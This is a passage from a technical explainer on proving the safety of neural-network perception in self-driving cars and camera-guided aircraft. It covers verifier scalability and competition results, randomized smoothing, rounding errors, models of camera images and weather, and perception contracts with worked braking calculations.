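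NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to verify. The aircraft networks have 300 units in six layers of 50, which would give 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on-off patterns if every combination were possible. But they have only five inputs, which limits the patterns that can occur. Fifty flat boundaries can divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2.4 million regions, and each later layer can divide each region into at most 2.4 million more. At most about 2 × 10³⁸ patterns can therefore occur. That is still far too many to list, but it suggests why having few inputs helps.

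For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and n hidden units, listing the regions takes time that grows roughly as n^((ℓ − 1)·d). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this growth rate is essentially the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that every method for solving 3-SAT with m variables needs time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cm), for some fixed c above zero.

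The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster algorithm for 3-SAT with a machine-checked proof, and Anthropic followed with its own. The claim that listing regions is essentially optimal relied on the hypothesis, so it no longer has that support. The NP-completeness result still stands because it never depended on the hypothesis. A separate result from Froese and colleagues also stands, and it places the problem in classes that researchers believe remain hard even when the number of inputs is small.

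The loss of a hardness proof does not provide a fast method of verification. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that consequences of the hypothesis may still be true even though the hypothesis is false. It adds that the new algorithm doesn't help with some other NP-complete problems, because rewriting them as 3-SAT creates too many variables. Rewriting a network's weights as true-or-false conditions would probably also create too many. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. According to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

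### Where scale stands in 2026

The yearly VNN-COMP competition gives the clearest picture of what verifiers can do. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, and whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each of its problems. α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on a few of the benchmarks differ widely:

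| Network | Adjustable numbers | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | much reduced | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
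| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The verifier solved the problems for the largest network in the table but failed on more than a third of those for transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. Success rates in different rows aren't strictly comparable, though, because the proposers of some benchmarks had removed the easy problems. The VGG16 problems also range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 values, and a change to one pixel leaves most of a network's units fixed.

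Object detectors are closer than classifiers to what a car needs, because they report where things are as well as what they are. YOLO is a widely used family of detectors. For the competition, the α,β-CROWN team replaced most of a YOLO network with a much smaller one and shrank the images to 52 by 52 pixels. The detector proposes 845 boxes per image, and the requirement is that at least one of them still identifies the same object with enough confidence after the pixels change. This is a weak condition for an emergency brake, because it allows the detector to report a second object that isn't there and sets no explicit limit on how far the box may move.

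Transformers, the design behind chatbots and many recent vision systems, are harder to verify because they multiply computed values by one another. Splitting the problem into on and off cases doesn't make such a product linear. The competition's transformers have two or three layers, a simplified internal step, and an accuracy of about 60% on a task with ten labels. The allowed change to an image is one brightness level. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, against 123 for the competition's winner. Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, since its makers filtered out most images with known adversarial examples. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its score needs confirmation.

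The traffic sign result is the most discouraging for road vehicles. The traffic sign networks store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory, and the two most accurate identify more than 95% of German signs correctly. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness requirements, which allowed changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels, and the winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of them.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by penalising loose bounds during training, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos with ten labels on which ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy. With a radius of 2/255, one such network classifies 83.5% of test photos correctly, and 66.0% are both classified correctly and proved robust. With a radius of 8/255, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Some of the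 shortfall in proofs may come from the verifier rather than the network, because 2,994 of 60,000 checks across six networks reached the 1,000-second time limit.

### Randomized smoothing

Another approach uses only the network's outputs, so it works on networks of any size. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard version, which turns any classifier into a smoothed one. To label an image, the smoothed classifier adds random noise to every pixel and runs the original network on the result. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

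Let σ be the typical size of the noise on each pixel, and suppose the winning label comes up with probability p, where p is more than one half. Cohen and his colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance

R = σ · z(p)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Distance is now the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If σ = 0.5 and 99% of the noisy copies get the winning label, then z(p) ≈ 2.33 and R ≈ 1.16. The guarantee works because a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the original and shifted images share most of their copies and votes.

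The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can compute p exactly. Cohen and his colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of overstating it. If the estimate is not too high, the guarantee covers every image in the ball, including any an attacker would choose. This is stronger than saying that a random image in the ball will probably get the right label. Some verifiers in the competition can fall back on a statistical method, conformal prediction, when a network is too large for proof. Its sampling can easily miss an adversarial example, since such images may be extremely rare within the ball.

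On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, Cohen and his colleagues certified the correct label within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of the images they tested. That was far beyond what exact verifiers could do with networks of that size. But spread evenly over the 150,528 values in each photo, a distance of 0.5 lets each value change by only about a third of one brightness level.

The amount of computation is also a problem for a car. The emergency brake's loop runs 20 times a second, so certifying every frame this way would take two million runs of the network per second. A developer can use fewer copies, but that shrinks the certified distance. The network must also handle heavy noise, which makes it less accurate on clean images. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a car that runs the original network to save time has no guarantee.

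### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic using real numbers with unlimited precision, but a computer rounds the result of each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers described as sound are therefore sound only for the ideal network, not the one that runs. Bentley's proof of binary search failed for a similar reason, because it ignored integer overflow.

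The standard format for precise calculations, double precision, holds about 16 significant digits. In this format 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 instead of 1. Suppose part of a network computes

(2⁵³ + x) − 2⁵³

for some x between 0 and 1. A verifier that works with real numbers would prove that the result is x. On the computer it is always 0. If the program did the subtraction first, the result would be x after all. The order of additions can differ between processors, so the same weights can give different outputs on the developer's machine and in the car.

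Training is unlikely to produce weights like these by accident, but someone could insert them. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks that a leading verifier certified as robust even though they misbehaved when run. In ordinary networks, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly when a proof succeeds narrowly. To guard against this, developers can require the winning score to lead by more than the possible rounding error, but they must calculate that error for the processor in use. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also aims to account for rounding, using bounds on how fast a network's output can change.

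VNN-COMP tightened its rules on rounding in 2026. The input of a counterexample must now lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers run the network on that input with fixed software. If the output violates the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but the organisers can't use the result to penalise another tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on the numerical details of the run.

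Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94 results marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, while the winner had one and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner.

A clean record on test problems is good evidence that a verifier is correct, but it doesn't prove it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When a verifier reports that a requirement holds, that result can be checked in a similar way only if the verifier also writes out its reasoning for an independent program to follow. Some researchers have built verifiers that do this, and the competition's organisers hope to require it eventually. Requiring it now seems worthwhile for safety-critical systems,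 because the user would have to trust only a small checking program instead of a large and fast-changing verifier.

### Wrong answers and images outside the ball

A robustness proof shows that a network's output stays the same for nearby inputs, but not that the output is correct. The simulated car in Seshia's example estimated 14.5 metres instead of 30. A proof that the estimate stays within a metre of 14.5 for all nearby images would show only that the error is stable. Similarly, a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust at every radius, even though it misses every pedestrian.

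Researchers deal with part of this by counting only the images that the network labels correctly, as in the CIFAR-10 figures. But that works only where someone has supplied the right label, and nobody has labelled the new frames that a car records on the road. If there were time, the car could run a verifier on each frame to check whether small changes would affect the output, but this wouldn't show whether the output was right.

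Proofs about labelled images also don't extend to the frames a car will meet. Even for the handwritten digits that Geng and colleagues studied, none of the test images fell inside the balls around the labelled images, and street scenes vary far more. One VNN-COMP benchmark replaces arbitrary pixel changes with camera movements, which are closer to what happens on a vehicle. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 requirements. However, these movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, while a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves a metre between frames taken a twentieth of a second apart. Over that distance, nearly every pixel may change by more than any radius in these proofs. Fog and darkness can change the pixels as much even when the car is parked, so covering these conditions requires a different description of which images can occur.

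## Modelling the world in front of the camera

A proof about the emergency brake has to cover every image its camera could produce on a real road, in any light or weather the car is meant to drive in. Enlarging the ball around a labelled image doesn't achieve this.

On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a patch of pale road might measure 0.7 by day and 0.1 at night. A ball around the daytime image contains the night image only if its radius is at least 0.6. But the ball lets each pixel change by that much independently of its neighbours, so any pixel that started between 0.4 and 0.6 can take any value. The ball therefore contains television static, and may contain the same road with its lane markings moved or a lorry across it. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a ball this large includes images that no camera can form. No useful network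 could give the same answer for every image in the ball, because its answer should change when there is a lorry across the road.

When night falls, thousands of pixels change together because they share a cause. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) calls this a low-dimensional structure that pixel balls fail to capture. A better description would list a few physical quantities, such as the height of the sun, and give a rule for turning them into an image. Researchers have taken that rule from camera geometry, from a network trained to generate images, or from a driving simulator.

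The environment model also has to cover what other road users do. If it lets other drivers do anything physically possible, every car fails, however good its camera and brakes are, just as with the pedestrian who may appear at any moment. Suppose two cars approach each other on a two-lane road at 20 metres per second each and will pass 1.5 metres apart. One car can swerve sideways at 5 metres per second squared and close the gap in about 0.8 seconds. In that time, full braking takes only about 6 metres per second off the other car's speed. Even if the other car were parked, the first could drive into it.

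To set limits on what other drivers might do, Seshia and colleagues recommend using probabilities where data can support them and wide ranges elsewhere. They also suggest working out the weakest assumptions that would keep the system safe, so that the car can check whether they are violated as it drives.

### Camera models built from geometry

In an ideal pinhole camera, an object W metres wide at a distance of Z metres appears w pixels wide, where

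w = f · W / Z

and f is a fixed property of the camera. With f = 1,000, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide covers 25 pixels at 30 metres and 50 pixels at 15 metres. The formula also works in reverse. If a measured width of 25 pixels is correct to within one pixel, the sign is between 28.8 and 31.3 metres away. This is a proved limit on a perception error, which local robustness can't provide.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) develop this idea in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* for flat objects whose exact shape engineers know in advance, such as traffic signs and runway markings. They write the camera's geometry as a neural network whose weights come from formulas instead of training. This network draws a black-and-white image of the object from any camera position. They use these images to train a second network, which estimates the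 camera's position with a proved bound on its error. On real images of a traffic sign from an event camera, which records changes in brightness, the error stayed within that bound.

The bound holds only while the whole sign is in view. Camera positions that are far apart must also produce different images, which rules out some orientations of symmetrical signs. The real image must differ from the drawn one by no more than a limited amount, which mud, snow or glare can exceed. The method doesn't extend to pedestrians, because they have no fixed outline.

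Other researchers model whole scenes. Mitra and colleagues build the scene from triangles and divide the possible camera positions into regions where the image stays exactly the same. Their method took about an hour on its largest road scenes, which had up to 800 triangle edges. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses three-dimensional scenes made of up to 750,000 coloured blobs, which software can learn from photographs. Its method computes the lowest and highest value each pixel can take over a range of camera positions, such as a sideways shift of 10 centimetres.

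Every image the camera could take of the reconstructed scene lies between those limits. Some images it couldn't take also lie between them, because the limits treat pixels separately, but the limits follow the shape of the scene much better than a ball does. A proof that uses them applies to the reconstruction, which shows a place as it looked when someone photographed it and leaves out pedestrians who arrived later unless someone adds them.

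### Networks that draw the images

There may be no usable formula for a complicated view. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that no interpretable equation turns a physical state into a camera image. Researchers can instead train a network, called a generator, to produce the image from the state.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera on its wing. They trained the generator against a second network, which was trained to distinguish generated images from the training images. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two free values that represent everything else that varies in the image, such as which part of a centreline dash is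 in view. Connecting the generator to the steering network produces a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is small enough for a verifier to analyse. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting positions and headings.

The proof covers every image the generator can draw, but it leaves out real views that the generator can't draw. One generator the researchers tried drew only views between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out the dashes without warning. To catch such gaps, the researchers measured how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could draw. However, all the training images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of runway. The researchers had also reduced each image from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey, which cut it from 216,000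 numbers to 128 (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*).

Akinwande and colleagues' complete analysis of the small greyscale emergency brake also relies on a generator to model the camera. In their tests, the generator's images scored only 0.449 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, against simulated camera images kept out of training. The generator matched the average brightness of a scene but lost its structure. The most complete proof about a vision-based brake therefore relies on a poor model of the camera.

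For a colour version of the brake, the researchers built a better generator, whose free inputs are physical conditions such as lighting. A range of inputs therefore corresponds to a range of conditions that people can name. This generator scored 0.823. Using it, they proved that the car stops in time from 4,677 of the 10,000 cells of starting distances and speeds, and found failures in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 had not yet been analysed. To make the analysis feasible, they replaced the brake's perception network with a simpler one that misjudged distances by 0.38 metres on average instead of 0.17.

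### Searching a simulator with Scenic and VerifAI

Driving and flight simulators draw far more detailed images than these generators, but they are too complicated for a verifier to analyse, so engineers instead run them many times and search for failures. Scenic is a programming language for describing the scenes to try. A short Scenic program might choose a time between 6 am and 6 pm and place one car 5 to 8 metres behind another. VerifAI, the tool Dreossi and colleagues used to find the missed traffic cones, picks scenes that fit the description and runs them in a simulator. It scores how close each run came to violating the requirement, and some of its search methods use the scores to choose the next scenes.

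In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied both tools to an experimental Boeing system. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline. It had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay there. The researchers varied the starting position, clouds, rain and time of day across more than 4,000 simulated runs. The aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% of them and left the runway in 9.1%.

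Because the variables had a physical meaning, the researchers could look for causes. The aircraft veered off where another runway crossed the first and hid its markings. It also steered erratically on clear afternoons, despite the bright, sharp view. Its own shadow moved across the picture during those hours, and the erratic steering stopped when the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator. When they reran the failures with the true position in place of the network's estimate, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so perception was at fault. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to about 82%, and one retrained version left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, though it still couldn't handle the crossing.

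Like the search that found the missed cones, this one proves only that failures exist in the simulator. The percentages apply only to the mix of conditions the researchers chose, in which a stormy dawn was as likely as many kinds of ordinary afternoon. But the search found failures that Katz, Corso and colleagues' proof for a similar aircraft could not have revealed, because their images covered one short stretch of runway and they left other weather and times of day to future work.

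### From the simulator to the test track

The percentages that Seshia reported for the car turning right past a pedestrian come from Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They built a digital copy of a Californian test track from laser scans and photographs. They used VerifAI to search this simulation for dangerous ways a pedestrian might step out, hesitate and walk on, then repeated seven of the simulated scenarios with a real car and a dummy.

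Two of those scenarios had been unsafe in simulation. The team ran them eight times in total on the track, and five runs were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The other five scenarios had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs were safe too. Both samples are small. Even if the eight runs were independent, five unsafe runs would be consistent with a true unsafe rate anywhere from about 25% to 91%.

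Individual distances matched less well between simulation and track than the verdicts did. In one scenario the simulated car came no closer than 5.85 metres to the pedestrian, measured from the centre of the car, but the real car once came within 1.94 metres. In another, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Some of this variation came from the equipment, since the dummy had to be started by hand when a timer ran out.

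To measure the gap, the team reran the recorded track conditions in the simulator. They compared the car's real and simulated paths by the worst mismatch in position or timing, which was between 5 and 11 metres or seconds. By the same measure, repeated simulations of one run differed by only 1 to 4. A proved upper limit on the gap would let a guarantee carry over from the simulator to the track. The car had to keep a distance of at least 2.5 metres, so if the real car could be up to 5 metres from its simulated position, the simulated distance would have to be at least 7.5 metres. None of the seven scenarios reached that, and four measured runs can't establish an upper limit. The researchers concluded that their simulator alone wasn't accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

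More realistic images would have solved only part of the problem. The collision happened because the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The team blamed planning for four of the other five unsafe runs, in which the car switched between giving way and trying to get past.

### Steering networks in fog, darkness and low sun

Ghalan and colleagues combined simulated images with a set simple enough for a verifier. At each of many points along a road, they captured one clear image and one degraded image from exactly the same camera position, and blended them:

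x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_degraded − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 it has, say, the simulator's full fog. The verifier then handles one unknown number per camera position instead of thousands of pixels. The researchers split the range of s into 16 parts and used bound propagation to calculate bounds on the steering output for each.

They trained four small networks of 5,152 to 101,888 units in the CARLA driving simulator. Two were for a highway and two for an arterial road, which is a main urban road with tighter corners. On each road, one network learned only from clear images and the other from clear, fog, night and low-sun images. The networks only steered, while a separate program held the car at 20 miles per hour.

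The lane was 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves (3.5 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, on each side. If the steering is off by a constant small angle δ, a car with speed v and distance L between its axles drifts sideways in T seconds by

y = v² · T² · δ / (2L)

With T set to 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 2.19 feet, so the tolerance is 0.84 degrees. A bias of 1 means that the steering change caused by the degraded images, averaged over the whole road, equals this tolerance.

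On the highway, the verifier's verdict matched the simulated driving in all six cases with degraded images. The arterial road gave less tidy results:

| Network trained on | Condition | Largest drift when driven | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear images | fog | left the lane | no |
| clear images | night | left the lane | no |
| clear images | low sun | left the lane | no |
| all four conditions | fog | 1.95 feet | no |
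| all four conditions | night | 1.00 foot | no |
| all four conditions | low sun | 2.19 feet | yes |

For the clear-trained network, the bias was 0.69 in full fog and 0.37 in full low sun, both within tolerance. It was worst at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 at 41% fog and 1.87 at 60% low sun. A check of the full conditions alone would therefore have certified the network for both fog and low sun.

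Ghalan and colleagues say that these intermediate strengths explain why the car left its lane on every lap. That is doubtful, because the laps took place in full fog and full low sun, where the calculated bias was within tolerance. More likely, the average bias misses something that matters at full strength too. The researchers haven't yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, so nobody knows whether it would do worse there.

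The network trained on all four conditions drove safely in fog and at night but wasn't certified for either. Its bias stays within the tolerance when the fog or darkness has the same strength along the whole road. The bias exceeds the tolerance only if the strength changes between camera positions, about 14 metres apart, in a way that pushes the steering in the same direction each time. Such sequences exist, with biases of 1.179 in fog and −1.210 at night. Real fog is patchy and street lamps are uneven, but they are unlikely to follow such a pattern. The one certified case, however, used its full 2.19-foot allowance when driven.

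The blended images also differ from real fog. In uniform fog, an object's contrast falls exponentially with distance. Suppose full fog leaves 37% of the contrast at 20 metres and less than 1% at 100 metres. A half-strength blend leaves 68% at 20 metres and 50% at 100. Real fog thin enough to leave 68% at 20 metres would leave only about 15% at 100, because 0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15. The researchers first tried a physical formula for fog, but abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to its images than to the simulator's, even though the two looked similar. Blending has a similar problem with low sun, because it makes shadows fade in, whereas a moving sun would shift them.

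Averaging over the road can hide dangerous steering. A network that steers left by twice the tolerance for half the road and right by the same amount for the other half has an average bias of zero, yet the car would leave its lane in about 1.3 seconds. The researchers chose the average because judging networks by their worst single image rejected ones that drove well.

The results also depend on the value of T, which was fitted to the steering bias at which highway laps began to leave the lane. This makes the agreement on the highway less impressive. Using the same value on the arterial road was a fairer test, but some of the results there are sensitive to it. The ratio of bias to tolerance grows with T², so reducing T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would bring the fog result of 1.01 back within tolerance. At 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time, the sequences that made the other network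 lose its two certificates would also be within tolerance, but the low-sun result would still exceed it, at 1.23.

### New conditions and unknown variables

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a network and the data it receives in use. It can invalidate an environment model as well as the network, because developers usually build both from a fixed collection of images. Mitra and colleagues warn that guarantees from such models hold only while the system stays within a narrow operational design domain.

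Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose weakening a safety guarantee in proportion to the doubt about whether it applies in a new environment. They first use data from one environment to calculate a range for each of the perception component's error probabilities, and prove a limit on the chance of failure that holds anywhere within those ranges. They then collect data in a new environment and calculate how likely the error probabilities there are to fall within the earlier ranges.

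Suppose a proof about the emergency brake holds for any miss rate up to 3%. In a new city, the network misses the obstacle in 10 of 500 labelled images. If every miss rate seemed equally likely beforehand, there is about an 89% chance that the true rate is below 3% and the proof still applies. With 30 misses, the chance would be well under 1%. A company could run this check before it starts a service in a new city, but a car can't run it when snow begins to fall, because the calculation needs images already labelled with the right answers.

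New data doesn't help with the "unknown unknowns" that Leahy and colleagues describe. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues first included a tyre mark on the runway among their variables, then dropped it because it made almost no difference. They had not made the aircraft's shadow a separate variable, and they discovered its effect only because the flight simulator drew shadows anyway and moved them with the time of day. An engineer writing a mathematical model of the runway could easily have left the shadow out, and a proof based on that model would not have covered it.

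### Does a proof about a wrong model do more harm than good?

Critics can object that such a proof is worse than none, because people will trust the result and stop looking for failures. A narrower model is easier to prove things about, so a team that wants to finish a proof has an incentive to leave things out, which makes misplaced trust more likely. The aircraft's 128-pixel images and the brake's less accurate perception network are both simplifications that researchers made to get an answer. The word "certified" can also mislead, so Ghalan and colleagues have to explain that it means only that a bound stayed below a threshold, not that a vehicle is approved for the road.

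However, simulator tests also depend on a model of the world, and they cover fewer cases within it than a proof does. A proof's assumptions can also be checked, as with seL4. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, measured the generator's score and published it as 0.449. The objection is a good reason to report a proof only with evidence about its model, but it doesn't show that the proof is useless.

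Checking a sample of real frames can't show that the modelled set contains all of them. Suppose engineers check 1,000 randomly chosen real frames and find every one in the set. (This is a generous assumption, because a generator rarely reproduces a real image exactly.) They can then be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of real frames lie outside the set. At 20 frames a second, that still allows an average of 216 uncovered frames an hour, and these could all occur in the same conditions, such as the first snow of the winter.

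## Proving a system safe despite perception errors

Engineers can prove that a car is safe as long as its camera network's errors stay within a stated limit, even though nobody can prove that the network detects every pedestrian. They assume the limit holds, prove that the rest of the car operates safely under that assumption, and then gather evidence for the assumption. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. The proof deals with the brakes, the controller and the car's motion, which short equations can describe. The evidence has to account for pixels, weather and clothing, which the proof can leave out.

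### How much error the emergency brake can tolerate

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary pedestrian and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The brakes take effect half a second after the pedestrian comes within the braking threshold, and this delay includes the wait for the next camera frame. To stop, the car needs

20 · 0.5 + 20² / (2 · 8) = 10 + 25 = 35 metres

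The controller starts full braking when the estimated distance falls to 40 metres, and keeps braking until the car stops. If the estimate is wrong by at most 1 metre, the true distance is at least 39 metres, which leaves 4 metres to spare. At 10 frames a second the car covers 2 metres per frame, so the network can miss the pedestrian in two frames in a row at the worst moment and the car still stops just in time. If the network misses three in a row, the car hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h.

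This calculation is already a small proof. It shows that the car stops in time if the network never overestimates the distance by more than 1 metre and never misses the pedestrian three times in a row. It needs no limit on underestimates, because they only make the car brake early. (The driver behind might want one.)

The tolerable error also depends on speed. At 10 metres per second the car needs only 11.25 metres to stop, so with the same 40-metre threshold the network could miss 27 frames in a row. A single limit for all speeds would have to be strict enough for the highest speed.

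How likely three misses in a row are is a separate question. Suppose the network misses the pedestrian in 1% of frames, and a fleet meets 100,000 pedestrians a day in this way:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of three misses in a row | Expected cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent misses) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1 in 400 | 250 |
| 100% (the same pedestrian defeats every frame) | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |

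Frames taken a tenth of a second apart show the same coat against the same background in the same light, so the first row is surely too optimistic. The miss rate is 1% in all three rows, so it can't distinguish between them, and developers have to test the network on recordings of whole approaches and count consecutive misses.

### Perception contracts

Mitra and colleagues describe a general form of this assumption called a perception contract, which is a stated relation between the true state and the network's estimate. The simplest contract allows the same error everywhere, which works when conditions are fairly constant but is too restrictive when they vary. Researchers therefore also write contracts as logical formulas or decision trees, which can allow larger errors where they do no harm.

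*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) gives two conditions a contract has to meet. Let M(x) be the set of estimates the contract allows when the true state is x, and let R be a set of safe states.

- Conformance: for every state in R and every environment that the contract covers, the network's estimate is in M(x).
- Correctness: from every state in R, if the estimate is in M(x), the controller's response keeps the system in R.

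R must exclude both crashes and states where a crash is unavoidable. If a car is 10 metres from a pedestrian and moving at 20 metres per second, it hasn't hit anyone yet, but no controller can prevent the collision. For the emergency brake, R contains the combinations of distance and speed from which the car can still stop in time.

Engineers can prove correctness with established methods for ordinary control systems, but even a perfect neural network verifier couldn't prove conformance. A verifier works with the network's inputs and outputs, while conformance compares the output with the true distance, which is not one of the inputs. Developers have to measure conformance instead, either in a simulator, where the true distance is known, or on a test track with accurate positioning equipment.

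The proof puts all the difficulty of perception into the conformance condition. Its main benefit is that engineers can measure whether perception meets this condition. They can check whether an estimate is off by more than a metre without defining what a pedestrian looks like, although someone still has to record where the pedestrians were. Engineers can also calculate how strict the condition needs to be. Mitra and colleagues describe a tool, Pacti, that takes a requirement on the whole system and a description of the controller, and computes what the perception component must deliver.

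In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) built an early version of such contracts for a simulated electric car that steers by camera along a lane 4 metres wide. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into up to 160 cells. In each cell, they fitted a formula to the network's typical estimate to account for any steady bias. They then calculated how far an estimate could stray from the typical one before the controller could steer the car further off course. They wrote the controller and the car's motion as computer code and verified the result with a program checker.

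To measure conformance, they counted how many estimates on a separate set of images fell within the limits. In some cells, more than 90% did. Very few did in cells where the car was close to the middle of its lane and pointing almost exactly the right way, because a deviation already close to zero will almost always grow a little. Failures there don't matter much, since the car is so nearly on course.

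Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading a figure such as 90% as the probability that the car is safe. They sampled positions and road types evenly, but in real driving some are more common than others. The figure could also understate safety, because a single estimate outside the contract doesn't necessarily take the car out of its lane.

Contracts can also help engineers choose an operational design domain. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a wide range of conditions and searches for a contract that meets both requirements. If it finds none, it narrows the range and searches again. Researchers used this procedure to find the lighting levels and sun angles at which an aircraft could land safely by camera, though these limits are only as reliable as the conformance data.

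### Error rates and lighting on the taxiway

A contract does not distinguish between a network that violates it once a year and one that violates it every minute. The probabilistic models of the taxiing aircraft do account for frequency, with a confusion matrix that records how often the network gives each estimate at each true position.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports some of these frequencies for Boeing's experimental taxiing network, based on 11,108 images. When the aircraft was in the middle third of the taxiway, the network placed it there 96.2% of the time. When the aircraft was in the left third and needed to correct its course, the network still placed it in the middle 68.1% of the time.

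Lighting also mattered. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading band correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They made a separate confusion matrix for each group and calculated the worst-case chance that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline during 40 steps, assuming it had at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

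| Light | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model chooses bright or dark independently at each step, even though the lighting stays the same throughout a run. Its result is therefore ten times too high for a bright run and little more than half the correct figure for a dark one. Multiplying 1% by itself for the missed pedestrian makes the same mistake, because it treats misses with a lasting cause as independent between frames.

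Separate matrices solve this only for causes that someone has thought to separate. If the aircraft's shadow confuses the network for ten steps in a row, the calculation still does not account for it. The images used to build each matrix also have to represent what the camera will record at every position in the lighting that matrix covers.

Watson and colleagues also deal with stretches of bright and dark whose order nobody knows in advance. They look for a condition on the aircraft's likely positions that holds again at the end of every stretch if it held at the start, provided the aircraft hasn't failed. If the chance of failure in any one stretch is then at most ε, the chance over k stretches is at most

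1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε at 3%, this limit reaches 46% after 20 stretches, so an error rate that seems tolerable for one short run gives a limit too high to be useful for a day's work.

Developers can also use confusion matrices to design the controller. In *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022) search for controllers that meet a required probability of safety given the network's measured errors. Their method also checks the network's outputs during operation, and the controller can respond differently to outputs that pass. A local robustness check can't show that a label is right, but it can still help if robust labels are right more often in the test data. The probabilities are again valid only if the test set is statistically representative of what the system will encounter.

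### Safe estimates without image data

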